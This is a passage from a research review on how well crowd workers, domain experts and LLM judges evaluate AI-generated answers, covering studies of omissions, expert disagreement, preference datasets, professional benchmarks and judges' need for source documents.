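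People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each. Physicians know what a message to a patient should contain, so they can notice what is missing. Ordinary raters usually don't know what a medical answer should contain and would probably miss more omissions, but neither experiment tested them.

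Patients' opinions of the radiology summaries fit this expectation. About 98% of patients were satisfied with the level of detail, whereas radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the original findings "extremely" or "very" well. The two groups answered different questions, and the summaries that radiologists rated lower may contain errors rather than omissions. Still, patients who cannot follow the original report have little basis for judging whether the summary left out something important.

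A list of required contents would provide a standard, but experts don't readily agree on what to put in it. In Chan and colleagues' study, medical annotators chose the four most important questions about a review from a set of ten. The overlap between two annotators' choices was 41%, meaning the questions both chose as a share of those either chose. Two people each picking four questions at random would overlap by about 27% on average.

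LLMs disagree about importance too. Fox and colleagues measured a kappa of only 0.18 between two models grading how much various medical details mattered. Two models using a written guide reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading different details, so the guide may not account for the whole difference.

Completeness also conflicts with relevance. Fox and colleagues point out that a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the consultation. A rater who rewards every additional fact will favor long responses, even when the extra facts make it harder to find the one the reader needs.

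### Usefulness

Raters seldom act on the responses they judge, so their ratings of usefulness are mostly predictions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied 162 crowd workers who had each worked with the model they rated, which was one of six. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.

Before starting, participants read a web page that introduced the model. The page described the model they would actually use to a third of them, a stronger model to another third, and a weaker one to the rest. Everyone then used the model for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after the tasks.

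People who expected a stronger model than they got at first rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 among those who expected a weaker one. The first group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and the second at 4.79. Working with the model narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and what they had read about it had no significant effect.

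Morabito and colleagues then examined what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The table gives standardized coefficients, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Growth in the person's confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
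| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that users rate how the product is pitched rather than the product itself, but that is a stronger claim than these figures support. The regressions predict the change in ratings, not the final ratings. Someone who expects excellent work from GPT-5 and gets it has no reason to change their rating, while someone who expects very little may raise theirs after getting mediocre work. Final ratings could therefore follow quality fairly well even if changes in ratings did not.

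The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated with people's at only about 0.30, although people's scores correlated no better with one another. This noise makes any real relationship look weaker. By contrast, the people who rated the model also reported their confidence and whether their expectations were met, so a pleasant session could have raised all of these answers.

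The lasting effect of the description is harder to dismiss because the researchers assigned the descriptions themselves. It is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys in which users know the model's name and reputation. Reputation should affect blind comparisons less, since it can influence raters only if they guess which model wrote a response.

### Length, format, grammar and staying on topic

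Ordinary raters judge more reliably when they can settle a question by pointing to the text. The best evidence concerns off-topic responses. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers missed most factual errors but almost always marked down a response written for a different prompt. Recognising that a summary is about the wrong article takes much less knowledge and attention than deciding whether it covers the right points.

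Length and format should be just as easy to judge, because anyone, and often a program, can count words or check whether a requested list is there. Deciding how much length should count is harder. Wu and Aji's crowd raters favored long answers with major factual errors over short correct ones.

Grammar mistakes and repetition are also easy to see, but raters don't always count them only against fluency. The repetitive summary in Fabbri and colleagues' example contained the phrase "camera camera camera". Crowd workers gave it a lower fluency score than the well-written summary, so they probably noticed the repetition. But they also lowered its scores for coherence, consistency and relevance by nearly as much. A developer who treated those scores as separate measures would conclude that the summary was less accurate, even though the experts had given it full marks for accuracy.

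## How far do experts agree, and when do they overrule the crowd?

Experts disagree with each other, though studies of ordinary raters often use them as the standard. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate answers to 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, one each from a team of doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated some answers as a whole and, for others, rated up to six randomly chosen sentences one by one.

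| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement sentence by sentence, under two scoring methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

One patient asked what causes ringworm, and Llama's answer also covered symptoms and treatment. A physician can check the sentence about antifungal drugs against medical knowledge without reading the rest. But physicians can reasonably differ about whether that sentence is relevant, because it depends on whether someone who asks about the cause also wants to know the treatment. When they rate the whole answer, they can see that it explains the cause, so the extra sentence matters less.

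Risks are harder to judge either way, because a missing warning, like any omission, leaves nothing on the page to check.

Rating answers sentence by sentence took 460 seconds per answer on average, compared with 239 for rating them as a whole. Rating only three sentences cut the time to about that of rating a whole answer, with similar agreement.

Agreement on correctness may have risen because the physicians found fewer faults, rather than because they became better at finding the same ones. The agreement figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories, however lopsided the ratings are. The average correctness score across the three kinds of answer rose from about 0.88 for whole answers to 0.97 for sentences. On a yes-or-no scale, two physicians who each accepted a random 97% of answers would reach a Randolph's kappa of 0.88.

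The physicians also seem to have shared a bias. They scored the doctors' answers 0.78 for correctness when they rated each answer as a whole, but 0.99 when they rated it sentence by sentence. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians mistook length for substance, much as Wu and Aji's crowd did. The physicians may instead have counted omissions as errors, which they could do only when rating the whole answer.

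Some of what these six physicians judged was outside their specialties. The questions concerned general primary care, while the physicians' fields included pathology, radiology and surgery. The researchers recruited them on a freelance site for $25 an hour.

### Crowd and expert labels for the same comparisons

In *Whose Gold?* (2026), Jha, an independent researcher, tested how much it matters whether a developer hires crowd workers or experts. The study used MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

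The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, so half the time there was no shared expert verdict to compare with the crowd's. Jha therefore focused on 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd and the experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pair preferred a response while the other pair judged the comparison a tie.

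Jha calls 9.2% a floor, since raters are more likely to be unanimous when a comparison is easy. The 9.2% is about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the whole collection. But the figure depends heavily on how comparisons are treated when a pair of raters disagreed. If an arbitrary rule picks a winner in those cases, the share of reversals can reach 29.8%.

It is also unclear how many of these reversals come from expertise. Suppose all four raters came from the same pool, and each independently picked the better response two thirds of the time, the worse one a sixth of the time, and a tie the remaining sixth.

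| | Four interchangeable raters | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| The two raters in a pair disagree | 50% | 50.1% (experts) |
| Both pairs are unanimous | 25% | 27.6% |
| Unanimous pairs give different verdicts | 20% | 23.6% |
| Unanimous pairs pick opposite winners | 10% | 9.2% |

Inconsistent raters with identical training could therefore produce nearly the same results. Because real comparisons vary in difficulty, chance reversals between unanimous pairs of raters should be rarer than in the table, so the crowd and the experts probably do differ somewhat. Three LLM judges also agreed slightly more often with the crowd than with the experts. To find out how much of the gap comes from expertise, researchers would need to compare pairs of crowd workers with other pairs of crowd workers.

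A second data set also suggests caution. Jha compared the verdicts of the researchers who created MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, with those of experts they had recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. These two groups, both with some claim to expertise, differed about as much as experts and crowd workers did.

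On some tasks, experts overrule ordinary raters mostly when the raters disagree with each other. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from TikTok for hostility to immigrants without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert changed 14 labels, 11 of them on items where the crowd was split. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of unanimous items but only 71.8% of split ones.

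A developer could save money by sending experts only the items that ordinary raters disagree on. This would work for hostility, which most people can recognise in a text, but much less well for errors that nearly everyone misses. For example, the raters might all accept the grapefruit reply, in which case no pharmacist would see it.

### Why a ranking can stay the same

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by the crowd's labels and then by the experts', and got the same order both times. A ranking uses each model's average over thousands of comparisons, so results that reverse in a model's favour offset those that reverse against it. For example, if changing the raters reverses 300 of a model's 3,000 results, 160 in its favour and 140 against, its win rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points.

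Replacing experts with the crowd changed the models' actual win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two neighbours on the leaderboard swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Those differences had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. From the top down, the gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha resampled the comparisons and estimated a 28% chance that at least one model would change rank.

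Longer leaderboards pack more models into the same range, which makes the gaps smaller. If p is the chance that two neighbours swap, and each pair is treated as independent, the chance that at least one pair among K models swaps is

1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1).

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
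| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

Jha trusts these estimates because the first row matches the 28% from resampling, but the match looks like a coincidence. The table assumes that the six models are evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the same formula gives about 60%. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the general point holds because smaller gaps are easier to overturn. A swap at the top of a ranking could change which model a company buys, though few people will care if the 14th and 15th of 20 models trade places.

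A reward model learns from individual comparisons rather than an average across six models, so a reversed label trains it to score the worse response higher. Random reversals mostly weaken what it learns, but when reversals follow a pattern, such as a crowd's preference for confident medical answers, the model learns that pattern. Jha expects this to harm training but did not test it.

### Agreement in professional benchmarks

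Experts judge quite different things in recent benchmarks of professional work. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation, such as legal documents or engineering designs, without being told whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, physicians decided whether medical responses met general criteria, such as those on referring emergencies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

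Other benchmarks use much more specific criteria. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting whether reports met criteria written for each task. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators with PhD-level training decided whether research reports contained particular pieces of knowledge. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), by contrast, two experts gave overall scores to skills for medical research agents.

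| What the experts judged | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a report meets a specific criterion | Wang, Jung and colleagues | Kappa of 0.91 |
| Whether a report contains a piece of knowledge | *DRBench Pro* | Kappa of 0.84 |
| Whether a medical response meets a general criterion | Borgohain and Mariathas | Split on 22.5% of cases |
| Which of two pieces of work is better | Patwardhan and colleagues | 71%, with half credit when one expert calls a tie |
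| Overall rank of an agent's skill | *MedSkillAudit* | Same rank 37% of the time, kappa of 0.27 |

The HealthBench physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, which would produce about 65% agreement by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.37. On GDPval, guessing would produce at least 50% agreement, so the professionals' 71% is modest for people who spent an hour on each decision. They also agreed less about the best models, whose work was harder to tell from a person's.

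Experts agree so closely on specific criteria because someone else has already made the difficult judgment of how much each one matters. For example, one ProfBench criterion requires a finance memo to state that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its rating, and the expert only has to check whether the statement is there. Similarly, *DRBench Pro* told annotators to judge what the report contained without filling gaps from their own knowledge.

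Writing the criteria takes more judgment. Reviewers wanted improvements to 41.4% of the criteria that Wang, Jung and colleagues collected. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, other experts agreed that 93.9% of the finished criteria were justified. That supports the listed criteria, but an expert who reviews them one at a time may not notice that an important one is missing.

High agreement, even among experts, can also arise because nearly all the items fall into one category. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked trained workers and subject experts whether clients would accept AI agents' work on freelance projects. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but they accepted even the best agent's work on only 2.5% of the projects. Two people who each accepted 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time.

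Some newer benchmarks provide less information about agreement. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, found that several benchmarks with detailed criteria reported only how far LLM judges agreed with one another, not with people, or didn't report agreement at all. HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, has 525 cases, each with its own criteria developed by physicians. If these criteria are specific enough, they should be easier to apply consistently than HealthBench's general ones.

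Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee agreement about how to communicate it. A medical degree better qualifies someone to judge whether advice is true than whether it will frighten the reader. In *MATRI* (2026), experts rated a maternal health assistant's answers, and their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication, which covered tone, clarity and alarmism. These figures are rough because they rest on fewer than 80 overlapping ratings per quality.

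### One right answer, or several defensible ones?

Expert disagreement can be noise, meaning that each expert tries to measure the same thing and sometimes gets it wrong. Averaging their scores suits this kind of disagreement. Experts can also have legitimate differences of professional judgment, and averaging can then produce a score that no expert would defend.

A simple way to look for noise is to ask an expert the same question twice. Bologna and colleagues had each physician rate six answers again at the end of the study. On whole answers, physicians repeated their own ratings 97% of the time for correctness and 86% for relevance, but only 47% for risk communication. Different physicians agreed about risks roughly 49% of the time (converted from a kappa of 0.24 on a three-point scale), so a physician was no more likely to agree with their own earlier rating than with a colleague's. This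 suggests that the disagreement about risks was mostly noise, though the evidence is weak because there were only 36 repeated ratings per quality.

Averaging several experts' ratings reduces this kind of noise. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four school counselling experts rated the same 24 sessions. Two experts gave the same score 47% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time. A single expert's rating had a reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.82 for the average of all four.

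Psychiatrists in another study disagreed more systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained for 90 minutes, then rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental health messages. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses), was 0.20 for correctness and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. They differed most over responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

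The experts agreed least on how well a response explained the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a response deserved a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

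Two people making random mistakes would not differ so consistently. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects differences in clinical philosophy that better measurement can't resolve. Their conclusion is convincing for ratings of the limits of an AI, but less so for the other qualities. The psychiatrists explained their reasoning only after they had finished rating, when it is easy to make scores sound more principled than they were. None of them rated a response twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

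Physicians in HealthBench show little sign of being consistently strict or lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions, and the criterion explained 15.8%. They treat the remaining 81.8% as inconsistency in how physicians judged particular cases. This overstates the inconsistency, because the remainder also includes real differences in quality between responses. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of the total variation. Some of this disagreement could be principled, since two physicians may be equally strict overall but worry about different patients.

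A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine has no clear answer. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or left out information the patient could have supplied. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but researchers can fix it.

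One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to imagine who will receive a response, and may imagine different people. That, rather than carelessness or a clash of philosophies, explains this kind of disagreement. Two pharmacists could both know that the grapefruit reply's claim about bedtime is false, but if one pictures a healthy man on a low dose and the other a frail man on a high dose, they may still disagree about how strongly the reply should have warned him. Telling them his age and dose would probably reduce their disagreement.

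More information about the patient would not have reconciled the two psychiatrists, but a more precise question might have helped. They could easily agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI. The developer has to decide whether every response should do so, and averaging scores of 4 and 2 into a 3 doesn't settle that question.

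## Do LLM judges see what ordinary raters miss?

By 2023, GPT-4 was much better than crowd workers at telling correct answers from badly wrong ones. Wu and Aji gave both the same comparisons between correct answers and answers with planted mistakes. Because GPT-4 had written the answers and might favour its own work, they also used Anthropic's early model Claude-1 as a judge.

Wu and Aji knew which answers were wrong, so their experiment tests whether an LLM judge is right, not just whether it agrees with people.

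GPT-4's choices gave the correct answer an Elo rating of 1482 and the answer with several major errors a rating of 861. That gap is 621 points, compared with 66 for the crowd. The table compares the two LLMs with the crowd and the graduates, again showing the correct answer's expected score against each flawed or shorter version.

| The correct answer against | Crowd | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
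|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Bad grammar | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct but half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

Both LLMs penalised major errors more than the graduates did, but neither was much better than a person at catching a single invented name or wrong number. The LLMs also scored higher partly because people declared more ties, which pulls their percentages towards 50%.

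GPT-4 was worse at deciding how much an error should count. It rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one (1206 against 1096), and an answer with several major errors above a correct one in bad grammar (861 against 771). Its written justifications show that it sometimes noticed major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. The prompt required one verdict covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which partly encouraged the preference for length.

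Asking for separate verdicts significantly improved GPT-4's judgments of accuracy, though it had helped the crowd little. Separate verdicts help a judge that noticed an error but let something else outweigh it, and do little for one that missed the error.

GPT-4 penalised major errors more reliably than either the crowd or the graduates. It would still have looked like a poor judge if measured only by its agreement with them, because its kappa was 0.11 with the crowd and 0.09 with the graduates.

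### Closer to the crowd than to specialists

Researchers rarely have an answer key for specialist subjects, so they usually compare LLM judges with experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert chose the better answer in 25 pairs from their own field, with one answer in each pair written by GPT-4o and the other by the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and ten lay people per field judged the same pairs.

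| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with specialists, when told to act as one | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with lay people, when told to act as a specialist | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The 60% figure is 15 of 25 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. Telling GPT-4 to act as a specialist changed each figure by one pair.

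Szymanski and colleagues report that the difference between lay people and specialists is highly significant (p < 0.0001). A test on 25 pairs per field could not produce a p-value that small from these percentages. Their calculation seems to treat each person's judgment as independent, although all ten people in a group read the same pairs. The results suggest a difference, but it is much less certain than Szymanski and colleagues imply.

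The specialists' comments suggest what GPT-4 overlooked. One dietitian objected to an answer that blamed carbohydrates alone for a health risk. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 seldom mentioned such problems in its explanations and often repeated details from the answers. But it wrote each explanation after picking a winner, so the explanations may not show how it chose.

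GPT-4 and the specialists also answered questions about particular aspects of the answers. The table shows GPT-4's agreement with the specialists, first when it was given ordinary instructions and then when it was told to act as a specialist.

| Aspect | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56%, 67% | 80%, 80% |
| Clarity | 55%, 60% | 70%, 40% |
| Professional standards | 80%, 80% | 64%, 73% |
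| Educational value | 55%, 45% | 60%, 70% |
| Fit to the individual | 56%, 44% | 67%, 67% |

Each percentage rests on only about ten comparisons, so the table can't show which aspects GPT-4 judges best. Even the fall from 70% to 40% for clarity amounts to about three comparisons. Judging by the comments, GPT-4 and the specialists may have disagreed about clarity because GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, while specialists often wanted a short one. One psychologist praised a brief answer because more information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

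Jha used a much larger sample to measure how much more often LLM judges agree with ordinary raters than with experts. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models each judged 2,500 of the MultiPref comparisons twice, with the responses in both orders. When a model gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the majority of ordinary raters more often than with the majority of experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models. When Jha included the other comparisons, the gaps shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them were small enough to be due to chance.

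None of the three models agreed closely with either the crowd or the experts. Even on the comparisons where their verdicts were consistent, they agreed with the crowd 47% to 54% of the time and with the experts 43% to 47%, with a tie as a possible verdict. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the models' choices in 24% to 45% of comparisons. In a separate test, Jha changed only the required reply format, and one model gave the same verdict just 47% of the time.

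Developers mostly train models on crowd workers' preferences, which may be why the LLM judges leaned towards the crowd. Jha couldn't test this because the three models' training data wasn't known. The most consistent judge leaned least towards the crowd, which led Jha to withdraw an earlier explanation based on random error.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human ratings. Where people had rated on a scale, every model's ratings correlated more strongly with the ratings of non-experts than with those of experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts and LLMs may both rely on surface features, but they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different material, so the experts' tasks may have been harder.

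All three studies have weaknesses, but their results point in the same direction. A developer who reports that an LLM judge "agrees with humans" should therefore specify which human raters the judge was compared with.

### Which qualities do LLM judges rate like people?

An LLM's empathy ratings matched experts' ratings about as closely as the experts' ratings matched one another, but LLM judges do much worse on some other qualities. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings in JUDGE-BENCH matched people's. For comparison, the last column shows how closely one person's ratings matched the combined ratings of everyone who judged the same material.

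| What the judge rated | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, on six qualities | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Whether a summary agrees with its article | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English-to-German translations from 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries, on four qualities | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chat about set topics, on four qualities | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
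| Chat between invented characters, on four qualities | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o matched people less well when rating chats than when judging whether a summary was faithful to its article, even though it could read everything it needed to rate the chats. So whether a quality is visible in the text is a poor guide to whether an LLM judge will rate it as people do. Every model matched people poorly on how engaging a text was. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest to people on acceptability and verbosity, while two Mistral models came closest on coherence and consistency.

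Some of the lowest scores also reflect models' failure to give a rating. On medical safety, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.01, but many models responded to such prompts with explanations instead of ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced these invalid responses with random ratings.

JUDGE-BENCH also tests whether good presentation misleads an LLM judge. The judge chooses which of two responses follows an instruction, and in the adversarial version the worse response has some superficial appeal. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on ordinary pairs to 0.58 on adversarial ones, and the larger Mixtral model's fell from 0.72 to 0.20. If the better response came first half the time, those kappas correspond to a fall in accuracy from 92% to 79% for GPT-4o and from 86% to 60% for Mixtral.

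Legal writing shows how much knowing the right answer helps. In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models draft rulings for Chinese appeal courts and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to score them. Four legal experts then rated 50 cases as a check.

| What the judge scored | Correlation with legal experts |
|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.77 |
| Legal reasoning | 0.71 |
| Use of the law | 0.63 |
| Facts | 0.45 |

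DeepSeek's instructions referred to the court's actual verdict and required a zero for any draft that ruled the other way. Scoring the verdict therefore mostly meant comparing two outcomes, so the high correlation is unsurprising. To score the facts, DeepSeek had to check whether the draft described the case accurately and included the new evidence from the appeal. LLM judges are poor at noticing omissions, which may partly explain the lower correlation for facts. With 50 cases, only the gap between verdict and facts is large enough to be fairly reliable.

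An LLM judge can also apply a familiar word unhelpfully. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks mathematics teachers made in interviews. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and trained people rated a sample of 60.

Claude gave 59 of the 60 sentences full marks for coherence, usually because it found no contradiction. People's ratings varied more, so Claude's scores were almost useless for finding the weaker ones.

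Claude judged faithfulness too literally. When someone in an interview exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it the equivalent of 2 because the remark did not state astonishment explicitly. Claude also gave full marks to a sentence about a speaker's extensive experience as an educator, while people gave it 2.22. Han and colleagues picked these cases because the disagreement was so large, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

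### Full access to the answer, and still wrong

In Poland, candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, must write a legal judgment as part of an exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three models in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which received the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each cell in the table gives the committee's mark, then GPT-4o's.

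| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the law | 30 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 27 | 8, 27 | 4, 25 |
| Structure | 20 | 18, 15 | 10, 18 | 1, 15 |
| Logic | 10 | 7, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 9 |
| Language | 10 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 3, 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37, 88 | 30, 90 | 8, 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three judgments and GPT-4o would have passed them. The committee and GPT-4o agreed closely on the language of the better two judgments. The committee found irrelevant, misapplied and nonexistent legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 for the law every time.

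GPT-4o was more lenient to some of the three models than to others, so its marks were little use for ranking them either. It put only five points between the best and worst judgments, while the committee put 29 and found the one by Bielik, a small Polish model, close to incomprehensible. Unlike the committee, GPT-4o also ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's.

The committee members admitted that the judgments had looked legally sound to them too at first glance. They found the errors by reading closely. Karp and colleagues' result shows that an LLM judge can fail to use the right answer even when it has been given it. They tested only one judge on three texts, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen.

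### What does a judge need to see?

More recent judges still miss errors when they lack the material that would reveal them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) tested judges with and without the source that a response was supposed to follow.

In one example, someone wanted to know what it costs on average to build another floor onto a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

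The grapefruit reply poses the same difficulty. It is internally consistent, so to check it a judge needs a reliable source on the drug or an accurate memory of how long the enzyme takes to recover.

The researchers tested three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, but it scored lower without the document than Gemini Flash did with it.

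This test somewhat favours the conclusion. A claim can be true without appearing in the document, so without seeing the document, even a judge that knew every fact could not reliably tell which claims it supported. The result applies most directly to summaries and answers based on retrieved passages, and less to general questions that a model could answer from memory.

An LLM judge that can't see the source can also seem alert to errors while giving a developer almost no useful information. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results from checking sentences in news summaries.

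| | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences that it flagged | 93% | 84% |
| Correct sentences that it flagged | 80% | 31% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |

Crowd workers usually err by accepting too much, while this judge rejected nearly everything. The researchers made the problem worse by running the judge three times and counting a fault if any run reported it. But they did this for both columns, and the article still removed most of the false alarms.

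False alarms do harm when a system acts on them. In another experiment, models revised their own answers after reading criticism from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise without any criticism, the share rose to 87%. Criticism from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the share nearly as much as the first judge's did.

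In a test on answers based on retrieved passages, an LLM judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as with the full source but raised slightly more false alarms. For summaries of long documents, giving the judge the full source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The researchers think the judge couldn't make use of a source that long.

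### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

An LLM judge that doesn't know the answer to a question may do worse if it tries to work it out. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a mix of correct and invented answers to factual questions.

| What the judge saw | Correct answers that it flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 20% |
| The answer and the question | 54% |
| The answer, the question and the relevant facts | 15% |

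They suspect that once the judge was given the question, it generated its own answer and marked others wrong for differing from it. The instructions in the first two conditions also differed in wording, so this explanation is unproven. It is plausible, though, because the questions were hard to answer from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 45% right unaided and 95% when it had the relevant facts.

A judge can therefore grade answers to questions it could not have answered itself, as long as someone gives it the evidence and checking is easier than solving. It then only has to compare the answer with the evidence. The Polish exam is a reason to doubt that this works in harder cases, where a judge must follow a legal argument to see whether it applies the law correctly.

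## What helps raters check more than they could unaided?

A developer can help ordinary raters check more qualities of a response by giving them more knowledge, time or tools. For example, few people know whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area under Korean fire-safety law, but almost anyone could grade an answer if they had the correct one and the relevant statute.

### Reference answers

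The corridor question comes from a benchmark that Chae, Yeom and colleagues built partly from 876 questions sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency (*Beyond Case Law*, 2026). GPT-4o answered the questions and graded its own answers. As a check, two of the researchers, who work in data science rather than law, independently graded the same answers with access to the agency's official answers and the relevant legal documents. They accepted about 72% of the answers and reached a kappa of 0.88, which means they gave the same verdict roughly 95% of the time.

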